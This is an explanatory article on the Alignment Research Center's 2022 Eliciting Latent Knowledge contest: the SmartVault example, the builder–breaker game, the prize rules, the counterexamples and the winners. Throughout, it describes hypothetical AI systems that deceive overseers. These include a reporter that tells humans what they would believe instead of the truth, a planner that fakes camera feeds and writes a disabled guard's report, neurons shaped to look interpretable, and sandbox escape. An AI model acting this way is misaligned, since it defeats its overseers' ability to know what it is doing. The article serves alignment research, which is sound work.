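# The Alignment Research Center's 2022 prize for Eliciting Latent Knowledge: announcement and rules

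## The problem entrants were given: the SmartVault and the builder–breaker game

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The problem is how to train a model to answer honestly straightforward questions whose answers it knows. In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed solutions, including partial ones. (The contest has nothing to do with the ARC Prize, which concerns a reasoning benchmark called ARC-AGI.)

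ARC was then a new non-profit in Berkeley, California, which Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. Its recruitment notice for early 2022, *ARC is hiring*, lists two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu. They worked almost entirely with pen and paper, looking for AI training methods that would keep working however large the models became and whatever went on inside them.

Entrants had to start from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a long report that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had published a month earlier. It describes the problem, proposes a series of ways to attack it and explains why each one fails. The report was partly meant to teach a method. In *ARC's first technical report*, the post that released it, ARC invited questions, even confused ones, because it hoped some readers would start doing this research themselves. Christiano put the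 chance that a full solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building with a security system that protects a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators can work together against even very sophisticated robbers. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate all the machinery, so the owner trains an AI to do it.

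The core of this AI is the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of possible actions, and predicts what the camera will show next if the vault carries them out. Many action sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can still watch the predicted video and judge whether the result looks good. The owner collects such judgments and trains a second model to imitate them. A search procedure, which can be brute force in this example, then goes through possible action sequences, and the vault carries out one whose predicted video the second model scores highly.

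The procedure scores each action sequence on its predicted video, without checking whether the diamond is still there. Suppose some action sequence lets a thief take the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. A good predictor will correctly predict a video of a diamond on its pedestal, and the imitated human judge will approve. The search may well choose that plan over a real defense, which could be much harder to carry out.

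Christiano and colleagues favored adding sensors, including cameras pointed at other cameras, but did not want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable planner might get around all of them at once, and nobody can know beforehand whether it will. They also disliked that the owner would have to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. A guard sent in to look is just another sensor, and in the case that worried them most, the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report. They did not expect everyone to refrain from building such planners, because somebody would have strong reasons to use the design if it worked very well.

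Their alternative was to get the information out of the predictor. After the thief leaves, the camera still shows a diamond only because there is a picture in front of the lens. A predictor that ignored the picture would wrongly predict an empty pedestal. So a predictor that reliably gets such cases right must account for the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. This information is the predictor's latent knowledge, and the predicted video shows no sign of it. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get a truthful no, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

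### A first round: the baseline strategy

ARC looked for a way to get that truthful answer by playing a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a case where it fails. *My research methodology*, an earlier post by Christiano, describes the same approach as alternating between a plausible algorithm and a plausible story about how it goes wrong. The first round covers the strategy most people would try first.

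**The builder's proposal.** One can picture the predictor as working in two stages, first figuring out what is going on and then turning the result into a video. The builder attaches a second output, the reporter, to the first stage to answer questions in words. People can't train the reporter on hard cases, since they would often give it wrong answers, so they train it on easy ones. For instance, they let a weak AI run the vault, because anyone watching can tell what it is doing, even when it clumsily tries to interfere with the camera. The builder then hopes that the reporter will stay truthful about plans that nobody can follow. This hope is reasonable because the predictor already understands the scene, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

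The breaker's test case is a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilistic dependence. One variable might represent whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on some wire. Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ stand for the first and second parts of the video, *a* for the actions and *w* for all the other variables. The predictor fixes *v*₁ and *a* at their actual values, computes the joint distribution P(*w*, *v*₂ | *v*₁, *a*), and outputs the part that concerns *v*₂. If it predicts that the video will show a diamond because of tampering, the tampering is represented somewhere in *w*.

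Suppose that the people who label the training data also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one with its own variables *h*. They see the whole video and the actions, infer P(*h* | *v*₁, *a*, *v*₂), and use the relevant variables to answer each question.

The builder wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which takes the predictor's variables and works out from them what the human variables should be. For example, the human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor's net has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and looks up which human value covers them. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say in general what these translating functions are, or even why they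 should exist, but in a case this simple the right translation is clear enough to proceed.

The breaker points out that training might produce a bad reporter, a human simulator. This reporter takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, runs the human's own inference on them, and gives the answer a human would have given. It ignores *w*, which held the information about the tampering.

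Here is how the two reporters answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| Scene | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | A diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen behind a faked image | A diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

The training data contain scenes like the one in the first row, along with obvious thefts where both reporters answer no. They contain no scenes like the one in the second row, because a human would have labeled them wrongly.

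Training cannot distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator. Let H(*x*) be the human's answer about scene *x*, and T(*x*) the direct translator's. The loss is a sum of penalties, one for each training scene where the reporter's answer differs from H(*x*). The human simulator outputs H(*x*) by construction, so its loss is zero. The direct translator's loss is also zero, because T(*x*) = H(*x*) in every scene the human has understood correctly. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model bit by bit to lower its loss, could therefore produce either reporter. Christiano and colleagues rejected the strategy because they had no argument that gradient descent wouldn't produce the human simulator, though they did not claim that it would.

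If the labelers get even one scene wrong, the human simulator copies the error and scores better than the honest reporter. The report mostly sets this problem aside, arguing that there are promising ways to reduce errors and that a method that worked with perfect labels would probably tolerate a few bad ones. For example, if 10,000 labeled scenes were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well under one in 10,000 would do no harm. Equal loss is the harder problem because it remains even when every label is correct.

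### How a round runs

In the methodology section, Christiano and colleagues set out the moves in order:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which it might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. This can mean pressing for more detail until an inconsistency turns up, or showing that training would find the wanted reporter after all.

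If the builder wins the argument at step 5, the breaker needs a new counterexample. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy, though in practice the builder often gets to revise the desired reporter first. ARC hoped the game would end with either a strategy that looks sound on paper and is ready for experiments, or a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes ELK look impossible.

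After the breaker won the baseline round, the builder proposed better training data. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scenes. If the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities a human could think of, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer then gives the wrong answer, and training penalizes it. The breaker responded with a reporter that does perfect inference within the human Bayes net, which amounts to simulating an observer who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. This reporter matches the operator's labels every time but still misses any trick that lies outside human understanding.

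A wrong answer counts for the breaker only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. The breaker can use a case where the diamond is quickly swapped for a fake, but not one where its atoms are replaced one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the original diamond is still there. ARC called this restricted problem "narrow" ELK, and the report covers only that.

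### Why an unlikely case is enough

ARC judged strategies by the worst case, so a single possible failure defeated a strategy, however unlikely that failure was. ARC feared that a method relying on AI being unable to outsmart people might work well up to roughly human level and break soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. Judging by the worst case was also practical, since it takes much less time to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out experimentally how it usually behaves.

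Christiano and colleagues accepted the objection that no real neural network reasons by tidy inference in one big Bayes net. They expected real models to use a messy mix of heuristics, deduction and methods nobody has thought of. But they argued that a predictor which did work this way would be neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, so a strategy that is supposed to work in every case has to work in this one. They also saw no reason why honesty would be easier to train into a big, untidy model, which probably does something like Bayes-net inference in places.

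A reader raised the same doubt about the human half of the test case in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) release post. Cotra answered that the builder can't dismiss a counterexample by calling it unrealistic. Xu added that ARC did not believe people reason with Bayes nets either, and used them because it is fairly clear in that setting what a solution should do. ARC had tried other simple cases, such as a mind that works by deduction from axioms, and much the same counterexamples applied. ARC's contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, likewise states that the Bayes net is one test case among several and that no strategy should rely on it.

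The builder has a defense if the scenario is impossible. *My research methodology* gives an example from Christiano's work on a different training method. In the failure story, an AI predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms. Christiano rejected this story because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself in full detail, which is impossible. But a version in which the AI uses some shortcuts and still thinks in terms alien to people was possible, and it undermined the method just as much.

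Given the goal, ARC's reply to the objection holds up, because someone who wants a strategy that never fails has to take every possible failure seriously. But we can't use the argument to estimate how often a reporter trained on a real network would turn out to be a human simulator, and a strategy that would do fine on nearly all real networks still loses the game. ARC says on its website, which in 2026 still refers readers to the ELK report for its agenda and methods, that the approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

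### The problem stated formally

An appendix to the report restates the problem without the vault. It starts from a model that someone would want to train even if they weren't thinking about honesty. The setup consists of an architecture M with parameters θ, a loss function ℒ, and an optimization algorithm that selects parameters θ* to make ℒ(M_θ) small. The SmartVault's predictor is one example of such a model.

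To solve ELK for that model, one has to supply a modified architecture M⁺. It has the same inputs and outputs as M, except that after producing its other outputs it can also answer a question Q in natural language. One must also supply a procedure for training M⁺ that uses a similar amount of computation. Call the parameters it finds θ⁺. The solution succeeds if the trained model meets these conditions:

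- It runs in about the same time as the original model.
- When nobody asks it a question, it does the original job about as well, so that ℒ(M⁺_θ⁺) is close to ℒ(M_θ*).
- When somebody asks Q, it gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer A′.

The limits on added computation and lost capability rule out some easy ways to be safe, such as replacing the predictor with a weaker one that people understand, or using a thousand times the computation to explain each scene to the human judges. ARC wanted methods that leave the AI nearly as capable as it would otherwise have been, because people tempted by the unsafe version won't give it up for something much worse.

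Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of what it means for a model to "know" something, so they listed signs of it. The question should be about something definite in the world, with observable effects that the human roughly understands. Some feature of the model's computation should track that thing, and the tracking should be part of why the model gets a low loss. A predictor shows both signs if it gets the faked video right because part of its computation tracks the picture in front of the lens. Even if a counterexample had every sign on the list, the builder could still try to argue that the model didn't really know. Christiano and colleagues called it unsatisfying to leave the final decision to human judgment, but they accepted this for the time being because every strategy they had examined failed in cases where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knew.

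## The announcement: prizes, deadline and how to enter

ARC published the ELK report on 14 December 2021. In the first days of January 2022, it offered to pay outsiders to take the builder's role and propose new strategies. On 5 January, Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that the contest was starting that week and urged them to enter. Karnofsky sat on ARC's board, had reviewed a draft of the report and was working on proposals himself.

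### The deadline

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) at first left the closing date open. A reader commenting under its post quoted the early wording, which said that ARC would evaluate entries as they came in until the end of January, but might stop earlier if it received more than it expected, or later if it received fewer. The reader said this made them much more hesitant to try. They had other commitments and wanted to spread the work over a couple of weeks, but the contest might close before they had submitted anything. They suspected that Karnofsky's endorsement made an early end more likely. Even a firm deadline the following Friday might have suited them better, because they could have tried to fit the work in before then.

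ARC later replaced this wording with a fixed date and said it planned to evaluate submissions received before 15 February. This was fairer to newcomers, who had to read a long report before they could start. ARC judged the entries in two batches. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first round covered entries submitted before 14 January, and the contest stayed open until 15 February. ARC didn't plan to spend time on later proposals, but it invited people to email promising ones and said it might consider them for a prize.

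In the comments on ARC's post, one of the organizers defined the official deadline as "before I check my email on the 16th", which they usually did at around 10 a.m. Pacific time. This gave entrants more than an extra day, since "before February 15" strictly excluded the 15th.

### The prizes

The Alignment Research Center offered the following amounts:

| Prize | What earned it |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | Any training strategy that, in ARC's judgment, handled all the counterexamples described so far |
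| Amounts in between | A promising idea that ARC had already considered, or a proposal that came with a new counterexample, clarified some other aspect of the problem or was interesting in another way |
| $50,000 | A strategy that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break |

ARC promised $5,000 to any proposal that met its standard, so entrants were not competing for a fixed sum. It did not announce a total budget or a number of winners. The announcement contains no $100,000 prize, though some secondary accounts mention one.

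To win $5,000, an entry only had to make the breaker add some new detail to the test case. The top prize of $50,000 could go to a strategy that took a new idea to break, but ARC did not define how new the idea had to be. The breaker beat the ELK report's trusted-operator strategy with just a more thorough human simulator. An entry that forced a change of this size would presumably have earned closer to $5,000 than $50,000.

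The intermediate prizes let people earn money for ideas ARC already had, and even for showing how their own proposals fail. ARC welcomed a vague, broad idea if it came with a new counterexample showing why that whole category of strategies fails. Entrants without a counterexample had to describe their strategy precisely enough for ARC to see how to implement it without guessing what they meant.

One person could submit several proposals, but ARC would not pay for each separately. It guaranteed at least the prize that the person's best proposal would have won alone, and warned that it might not add much to that, so entrants had little reason to split one idea into several proposals.

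ARC awarded all prizes at its own discretion and admitted that the rules were not fully precise. Entrants who wanted to know whether they were on the right track had to ask ARC.

### Sending in an entry

To enter, people copied a Google Docs template, filled it in and shared it with the contest's email address. ARC requested comment access so it could ask questions while evaluating the proposal. By submitting, entrants gave ARC permission to post the idea with attribution. They could publish it themselves once the contest was over or ARC had posted a counterexample.

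One reader wanted to publish a blog post on the day they submitted, arguing that science advances faster when other people can discuss an idea immediately. ARC preferred submissions to stay private until 15 February, although this meant that several people might unknowingly work on the same idea. To partly address this, if ARC received several similar entries, it might post the shared idea, with credit and a counterexample that later entries would have to handle.

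People could also email a rough outline before writing a full proposal. ARC said it would try to work out whether the idea might qualify, and listed the kinds of reply it would send:

- The proposal qualifies.
- It might qualify, but the entrant would need to make it clearer and address a particular issue.
- ARC can't easily understand it.
- It is unlikely to be on track for something that qualifies.
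- It definitely doesn't qualify.

ARC warned that it might not have time to answer everyone if it received more submissions than expected. It also promised to try to answer every clarifying question in the public comments, however "dumb". One reader asked whether a strategy had to work for nearly any model architecture and a broad range of questions. They thought this would make the problem unsolvable, in which case they would not attempt it. The answer was yes, approximately, although a strategy that worked only for transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, would still be interesting.

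Another reader emailed ARC two rough ideas, and ARC replied that the existing counterexamples were meant to cover them. The reader posted both in the comments so that ARC could explain why. One idea was to reward the AI for thinking in concepts that people share, so that its neurons would correspond to things like diamonds and robbers. Cotra answered that the best predictor might be one that nobody can understand, so anyone who insisted on familiar concepts could get a worse predictor and lose to a competitor without that requirement.

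Someone then asked why this objection did not rule out every other strategy too, since they all try to move the AI from a fast, simple human simulator toward something slower. Xu replied that the other strategies add to the cost of training the reporter, not the predictor. Training the reporter might cost about 10% as much as training the predictor, so doubling the reporter's cost would bring it to only 20%. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts could prevent it from reasoning efficiently at all. Readers of this exchange learned a rule that ARC had not spelled out in the announcement, that entries should leave the predictor's training alone.

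### What the contest was for

ARC gave two main reasons for holding the contest. It had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies and thought many people could contribute. It also wanted people to understand its research, and thought working on ELK was a good way to "get into ARC's headspace". ARC said a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so it would also reward ideas it already knew.

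Karnofsky said more bluntly that the contest "exists mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC". ARC did not mention hiring in the announcement, although it ran a hiring round in early 2022. The two accounts are compatible, because a person who can learn the problem from a report and then contribute a new idea has already done a small piece of ARC's work. The prizes also fit this reading, since paying thousands of dollars for an idea ARC already had makes more sense as a way to find researchers than as a way to buy research.

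Commenting under Karnofsky's post, Xu described a person with a relatively technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in mathematics or computer science, who had never really engaged with alignment. He would consider them a "pretty good fit" for alignment research if they produced a decent proposal after about ten hours with the report, ten hours resolving their confusions and ten hours looking for a strategy. For someone who had already thought a lot about alignment, he put the time at two to eight hours. Xu stressed that people who took longer might still make good researchers.

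According to Karnofsky, ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. In the comments on his post, for example, a machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience had thought of two strategies within two hours, but suspected a misunderstanding because they seemed so easy to come up with, and did not want to waste ARC's time. Cotra suggested emailing ARC a few bullet points, and Xu confirmed that ARC wanted to see the ideas.

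Karnofsky also wanted entries from people who would never work at ARC. He thought nobody knew how hard alignment would be, and that this made it difficult for donors and policy advocates to find useful things to do. Theoretical work like ARC's might help, and he believed more people would reason well about AI risk if they had tried such work. The contest was an unusually easy place to start, because an entrant had to make only one move in a game and the report contained plenty of examples. But he warned that the report was extremely dense and untested for clarity, and that most entrants would probably spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules.

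### How long it took

A reader of Karnofsky's post asked whether entering would take hours, days or weeks. Cotra had spent about 100 hours co-writing the report, mainly to make it accessible to more people. During that time, she spent less than half an hour on the beginnings of one idea, which she never developed.

She estimated that if she had started with the finished report, she would have needed about ten hours of reading and asking questions to reach an idea as good as that one, and about ten more to turn it into an algorithm with a counterexample. She gave herself roughly a 50% chance of winning $5,000 for those 20 hours, an expected rate of about $125 an hour. The chance of a larger prize made the expected rate higher.

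Karnofsky, who had almost no formal technical education, reported having spent 10 to 15 hours on the problem by 7 January. He spent several hours reading the report, several more thinking about the problem, often on walks, and another two or three rereading parts of the report and writing up rough ideas for ARC. He did not yet think he was clearly on track for a prize. After another 10 to 15 hours, he had proposals that would have won one if he had been eligible. He was not excited about them as progress on alignment, but he felt he had reached his goal of understanding the report well enough to nitpick it.

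Rohin Shah, who had a strong background in alignment, took about five hours to become very familiar with the report and another hour to produce a strategy and a counterexample to it. Christiano then helped clarify the result. Shah had not checked whether the strategy would have survived all the counterexamples that existed at the time.

These are rough estimates, and Cotra and Karnofsky had both talked with Christiano about AI safety at length, so a stranger to the field should probably have expected to need longer. Ben West, a manager at the Center for Effective Altruism who had done some machine learning but no technical safety research, took a week off work to try. He felt that within three days he had learned most of what he was going to learn about a junior safety researcher's work. By the end of the week he had a strategy that got past the report's counterexamples to regularizers, which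 are extra terms in the loss meant to favor the honest reporter. It failed on a very similar counterexample, but he had given himself only about a one-in-three chance of getting that far.

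## What a proposal had to survive to earn a prize

To earn $5,000, a training strategy had to handle all the published counterexamples, so that the breaker would have to specify something new about the test case to defeat it. A strategy that met this standard earned the prize even if the Alignment Research Center then broke it.

Entrants could also dispute the counterexamples. ARC had summarized them as a list of features the world might have, and an entry could argue that some of these features were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

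The requirements could get stricter during the contest, because later entries also had to handle any counterexample ARC posted in the comments. If two people submitted the same idea two weeks apart, only the first might qualify.

### Ontology mismatch

All of the published counterexamples rely on an ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts the predictor uses to represent the world and those a human uses. For example, people might think in terms of solid objects and fluids while the AI represents only atoms. Or the AI might make long-term predictions about society from alien principles that never refer to what any individual person wants. Christiano and colleagues were most worried about messy mismatches, where people might not recognize the AI's concepts as abstractions at all.

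ARC generously assumed that the humans have AI assistants that design experiments, check arguments and report honestly. But training these assistants takes computation, and a solution may use only slightly more than it took to train the predictor. Within that limit, gradient descent may learn things that no process people can follow would discover. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why. So if a strategy relies only on teaching the labelers more, the breaker can propose a reporter that simulates the best-informed labeler possible within the limit.

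ARC assumed that a correct translation exists and that the AI could find it fairly easily if training gave it a reason to, just as a quantum physicist can still talk about tables and chairs. So the mismatch doesn't mean that the AI has no concept of a diamond being in a room, a possibility one reader had raised.

In the comments on the announcement, Karnofsky proposed rewarding an AI for thinking in human concepts, which he called "force ontological compatibility". The AI would score higher if people doing "digital neuroscience" on it found more interesting things. This would directly address the mismatch between the AI's concepts and human ones, but it fell below the bar because the breaker could defeat it with a case already covered in the ELK report. Cotra raised that case in reply, in which the best predictor is one that nobody can understand. Cotra allowed that the idea might work in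 practice if the loss of performance was small and developers agreed not to build the more dangerous version.

Christiano also objected that a model rewarded for interesting neurons will develop neurons designed to look interesting. A good enough definition of "interpretable" might prevent this, but nobody had one, and finding one would be most of the work. To save the idea, someone would have to show that for any alien model there is an understandable one that performs as well.

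### The nine features

An entry had to work even if all of the following were true at once.

| | What the breaker may assume | Strategy it helps defeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two Bayes nets differ so much that the translation between them takes a very long description | Penalizing complex reporters |
| 2 | The human's net is far simpler than the predictor's | Penalizing complex reporters |
| 3 | The predictor's net is huge and each human concept depends on a fixed share of it, so translating takes enormous computation | Penalizing slow reporters |
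| 4 | Simulating the human's reasoning well enough is cheap | Penalizing slow reporters |
| 5 | The predictor can sometimes tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true | Penalizing reporters that read late stages of the prediction |
| 6 | The predictor's net, though huge, has a shorter description than the human's | Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors |
| 7 | The predictor foresees some tampering in which people would see nothing suspicious | Adding sensors |
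| 8 | After tampering, there may be no further action that reveals it | Running new experiments |
| 9 | Some undetectable tampering has nothing recognizably in common with detectable tampering | Comparing plans with known tampering |

**The sizes and computing needs of the two nets (1–4 and 6).** These features defeat regularizers meant to penalize the human simulator more than the direct translator. The simplest such regularizer penalizes complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how a person thinks, whereas a direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, so the penalty should favor the direct translator. The breaker responds by making the predictor's net bigger. The human simulator stays as complex as before, but the translator can grow without limit. To say how many people are in a room, it might have to work up from fields to atoms,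 then to molecules, and then to bodies.

A penalty for computation time has a similar problem. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes and a human concept depends on a thousandth of them, the direct translator has to look at ten billion nodes to answer a single question. The builder can reply that the human simulator also needs a lot of computation, since exact inference about the real world is infeasible in general. An encrypted message is an extreme example. But the human simulator only has to do as well as the direct translator on the training questions, which doesn't require exact inference, and both could fail on the encrypted message.

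The breaker may assume that the people asking the questions can't think of any that force the human simulator to do hard inference. But ARC deliberately left an opening for entrants, because it could not rule out that one of them would find a trick for generating such questions.

Under feature 6, the predictor's net is supposed to be simpler than the human's. This is compatible with feature 2, despite the apparent contradiction, because a net can be enormous when written out in full and still follow from a few rules, just as vast numbers of atoms obey the same simple laws.

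A predictor with a short description also defeats a cleverer regularizer, in which the builder penalizes reporters that work with many predictors. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. It might check whether the 38th node equals the 187th, which would be meaningless in a different predictor. A human simulator only needs to find the video and the actions, so it works with many predictors and is penalized. The breaker responds with a reporter that has memorized its own predictor. It simulates the human when attached to that predictor and gives nonsense answers when attached to any other, so it avoids the penalty. Memorizing the predictor adds very little complexity if its description is short enough.

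Christiano and colleagues worked through a more precise example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The AI reasons about individual cells. The humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its size grows in proportion to the pattern. The human model of how objects behave grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator can be simpler and faster than the translator, even though the world's rules are so simple.

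**Belief before truth (5).** The builder can also use the order in which the predictor works things out. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen and steals the diamond, and much later the screen rips on camera. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out the end of the video to know whether people will notice. So the builder penalizes reporters for using results that the predictor computes late.

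In the breaker's counterexample, the robber first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, whether or not the robber goes on to take it. A reporter that stops at the first argument for either "the diamond is safe" or "people will think the diamond is safe" can therefore answer before it is determined whether the theft will happen, and it will miss the theft.

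### How the list grew

The three tampering features (7–9) come from ARC's replies to outsiders. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* restated ideas from David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Rohin Shah, and described how each could fail. When the contest opened, ARC paid retroactive prizes for existing proposals:

- David Dalrymple: $5,000
- Ramana Kumar: $3,000
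- John Maxwell: $2,000
- Yonadav Shavit: $1,000

ARC then added the relevant counterexamples to the list, so new entrants had to overcome them too. Three of the four payments were below the $5,000 a qualifying entry would earn, and ARC did not explain the amounts in its announcement.

The outsiders' proposals relied on the assumption that some other sensor or experiment would reveal the tampering, or that hidden tampering would resemble tampering people could see. ARC accepted that both assumptions might hold in practice and claimed only that they could fail.

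Maxwell suggested installing extra "held-out" sensors, which the AI is never asked to predict. In ARC's version of the strategy, people check these readings before labeling a scene, so they sometimes notice tampering that the main camera missed. A reporter that simulates a person watching only the main camera then gets those scenes wrong.

The breaker responds with a better human simulator, which predicts the readings of all the sensors and gives the answer a person would give after seeing them. This need not take much more computation than before. The builder might try to keep the extra sensors secret, but the AI could notice them or guess where they are from the owner's past behavior. It doesn't have to be sure a sensor exists, because it can predict what the sensor would show and imagine a person looking at the reading.

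The builder can go further and train a model on real sensors, placed at random, to predict any sensor's reading from its description. People could then consult predicted readings from thousands of sensors that nobody has built. But the model is trained only on descriptions of sensors that existed. Given a description of one that doesn't, it may treat this as a sign that something odd has happened to the dataset and predict accordingly. It's also possible that no sensor would help. The Alignment Research Center imagined an army of tiny machines that replace everything in the room with copies and can fake the result of almost any experiment, for example by simulating the crack and producing a yolk when someone breaks an egg.

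One of the prizewinners disputed this in the comments, arguing that there are only so many kinds of sensor and that a small enough one would surely detect the machines before they were all active. This is a sensible reason to doubt that the attack would succeed, but the rules required the builder to show that undetected machines are impossible.

The builder could try to undo tampering after it happens by having an AI design an experiment that reveals it, instead of installing sensors beforehand. For example, the AI might guide the owner through building an X-ray machine that shows the vault is empty. The breaker replies that an AI asked to reveal tampering could tamper with the sensors itself and produce convincing evidence of a problem, even if nothing was wrong in the vault.

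The builder next proposes counting steps. Exposing tampering that has already happened should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch, so the owner can treat a vault as suspicious if a short sequence of actions makes something look wrong. Suppose that tampering for 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to undo. A simple attempt with *N* = 10 takes 200 steps to carry out and only 10 to expose, so the test catches it.

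The breaker has the thief tamper for longer. ARC's figures were 1,100 steps of tampering and 100 steps to undo it, but these don't work, because 100 is less than the 200 steps needed to tamper from scratch. The example works with *N* = 300, where the thief tampers for 3,100 steps and undoing it takes 300. The robbed vault now scores as less suspicious than an untouched one, where 200 steps are enough to make something look wrong. Under this formula, any tampering that lasts more than 2,100 steps goes undetected by the test.

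**Comparing plans.** A thief who fakes a camera image has to specify the image somewhere in the plan. If someone changed that part, the camera might show something physically impossible, revealing the tampering. The builder therefore looks for plans that closely resemble ones with visible tampering. In the breaker's extreme counterexample, the AI first installs a device that cuts power to its own motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing action 34,279 then stops the machine instead of producing visible tampering. A chaotic environment could have the same effect more naturally if a small early change altered which later actions were possible.

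### ARC's advice to entrants

The Alignment Research Center suspected that better data alone could not solve ELK. It was most interested in loss terms that depend on the model's internal structure, and it held strategies that relied only on the model's behavior to a higher standard. If one of those strategies did work, the center thought it would most plausibly do so by making cheating computationally difficult, perhaps with the AI's help.

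One candidate was to penalize inconsistent answers during training. A human simulator might report tampering in a scene where people can see it and deny it in a nearly identical scene where they can't. Under the penalty, it would have to keep its answers consistent across many scenes. Christiano and colleagues thought it could probably do this with little extra computation, by using a model only slightly larger than the human's to find the human's mistakes, but they described their argument as "very far from watertight". An entrant looking for a weak point in the published counterexamples could reasonably have started with this argument.

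ARC also told entrants to expect that "you get what you train for". The breaker would probably respond to any proposed loss function by describing a model that chooses its answers to minimize exactly that loss. One reader suggested training the reporter against a series of evaluators, from a very weak H₁ up to a human-level H₁₀₀. A stronger evaluator would catch and punish the reporter whenever it imitated the current one, until it learned never to deceive anyone. The reply was that the reporter might guess where the series was heading and imitate H₁₀₀ from the start.

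A reader asked how a reporter could imitate H₁₀₀, an evaluator it had not encountered in training. ARC answered with a thought experiment in which someone draws reporters at random and keeps the first that performs perfectly in training. That reporter might happen to imitate H₁₀₀. Gradient descent doesn't draw reporters at random, but the builder still has to argue convincingly that it would never find such a reporter.

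ARC recommended that entrants proposing a regularizer have at least one concrete case with all the listed features, and confirm that the regularizer prefers the direct translator in that case. Entrants did not need to worry that the original predictor had learned to pursue its own goals, unless their own training method would encourage this.

People who had a vague idea and no counterexample to it could submit it with one specific version that ARC could fully understand. Counterexamples that ruled out a whole category of ideas were useful to ARC, and its *ELK prize results* later grouped most of the entries into such categories.

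### What the comments clarified

One reader imagined two worlds with identical training data. In one, the question "Is there a diamond in the room?" is about the diamond, and in the other it is about whether the speaker believes there is one. The reader asked whether the reporter had to answer correctly in both. The reply was that ARC generally assumed people could phrase a question clearly enough, and that a capable predictor would know what they meant. A wrong answer would not count as a counterexample if it was plausible that people had asked the wrong question or that the AI had misunderstood.

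An entrant could start by trying to get a single question right, which might even be a productive way to do the research, but the resulting strategy had to work for other questions too.

Several readers asked how much a strategy could reduce an AI's capability or increase the computation it needed. One asked for an example of a strategy that solved ELK but made the AI much less capable. ARC's example was to train the model to predict what humans would predict instead of what will really happen, which gives up superhuman ability. ARC knew of no method that kept that ability and only required far more computation, and said that finding one would probably be most of the way to a solution.

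ARC was willing to overlook one family of counterexamples, in which the model breaks out of the sandbox that isolates it during training. One of the report's authors wrote that ARC would "definitely" pay $50,000 for a proposal if this was the only way it could find to defeat it.

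## How ARC judged the entries

### The results

ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to the people on this list:

| Winner | Prize |
|---|---|
| Sam Marks | $20,000 |
| Jacob Hilton | $10,000 |
| Jacob Hilton and Holly Mandel | $5,000 |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | $10,000 |
| "P", who asked to stay anonymous | $10,000 |
| Scott Viteri | $10,000 |
| Maria Shakhova | $5,000 |

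ARC counted eight winners, although the list has only seven names. Karnofsky would have won another $15,000, but his seat on ARC's board made him ineligible. Hilton was ARC's vice-president of research by August 2026, according to Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026).

Viteri may also have received part of an earlier prize. David Dalrymple, one of the retroactive winners, commented under ARC's first-round results that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea without something Viteri had written. He worked out Viteri's share using the Shapley value, a game-theory rule under which each contributor receives the average of what they add across every order in which the contributors could join. Viteri adds nothing if he joins first and half the prize if he joins second, so his share is a quarter. Dalrymple believed that ARC had paid Viteri that quarter.

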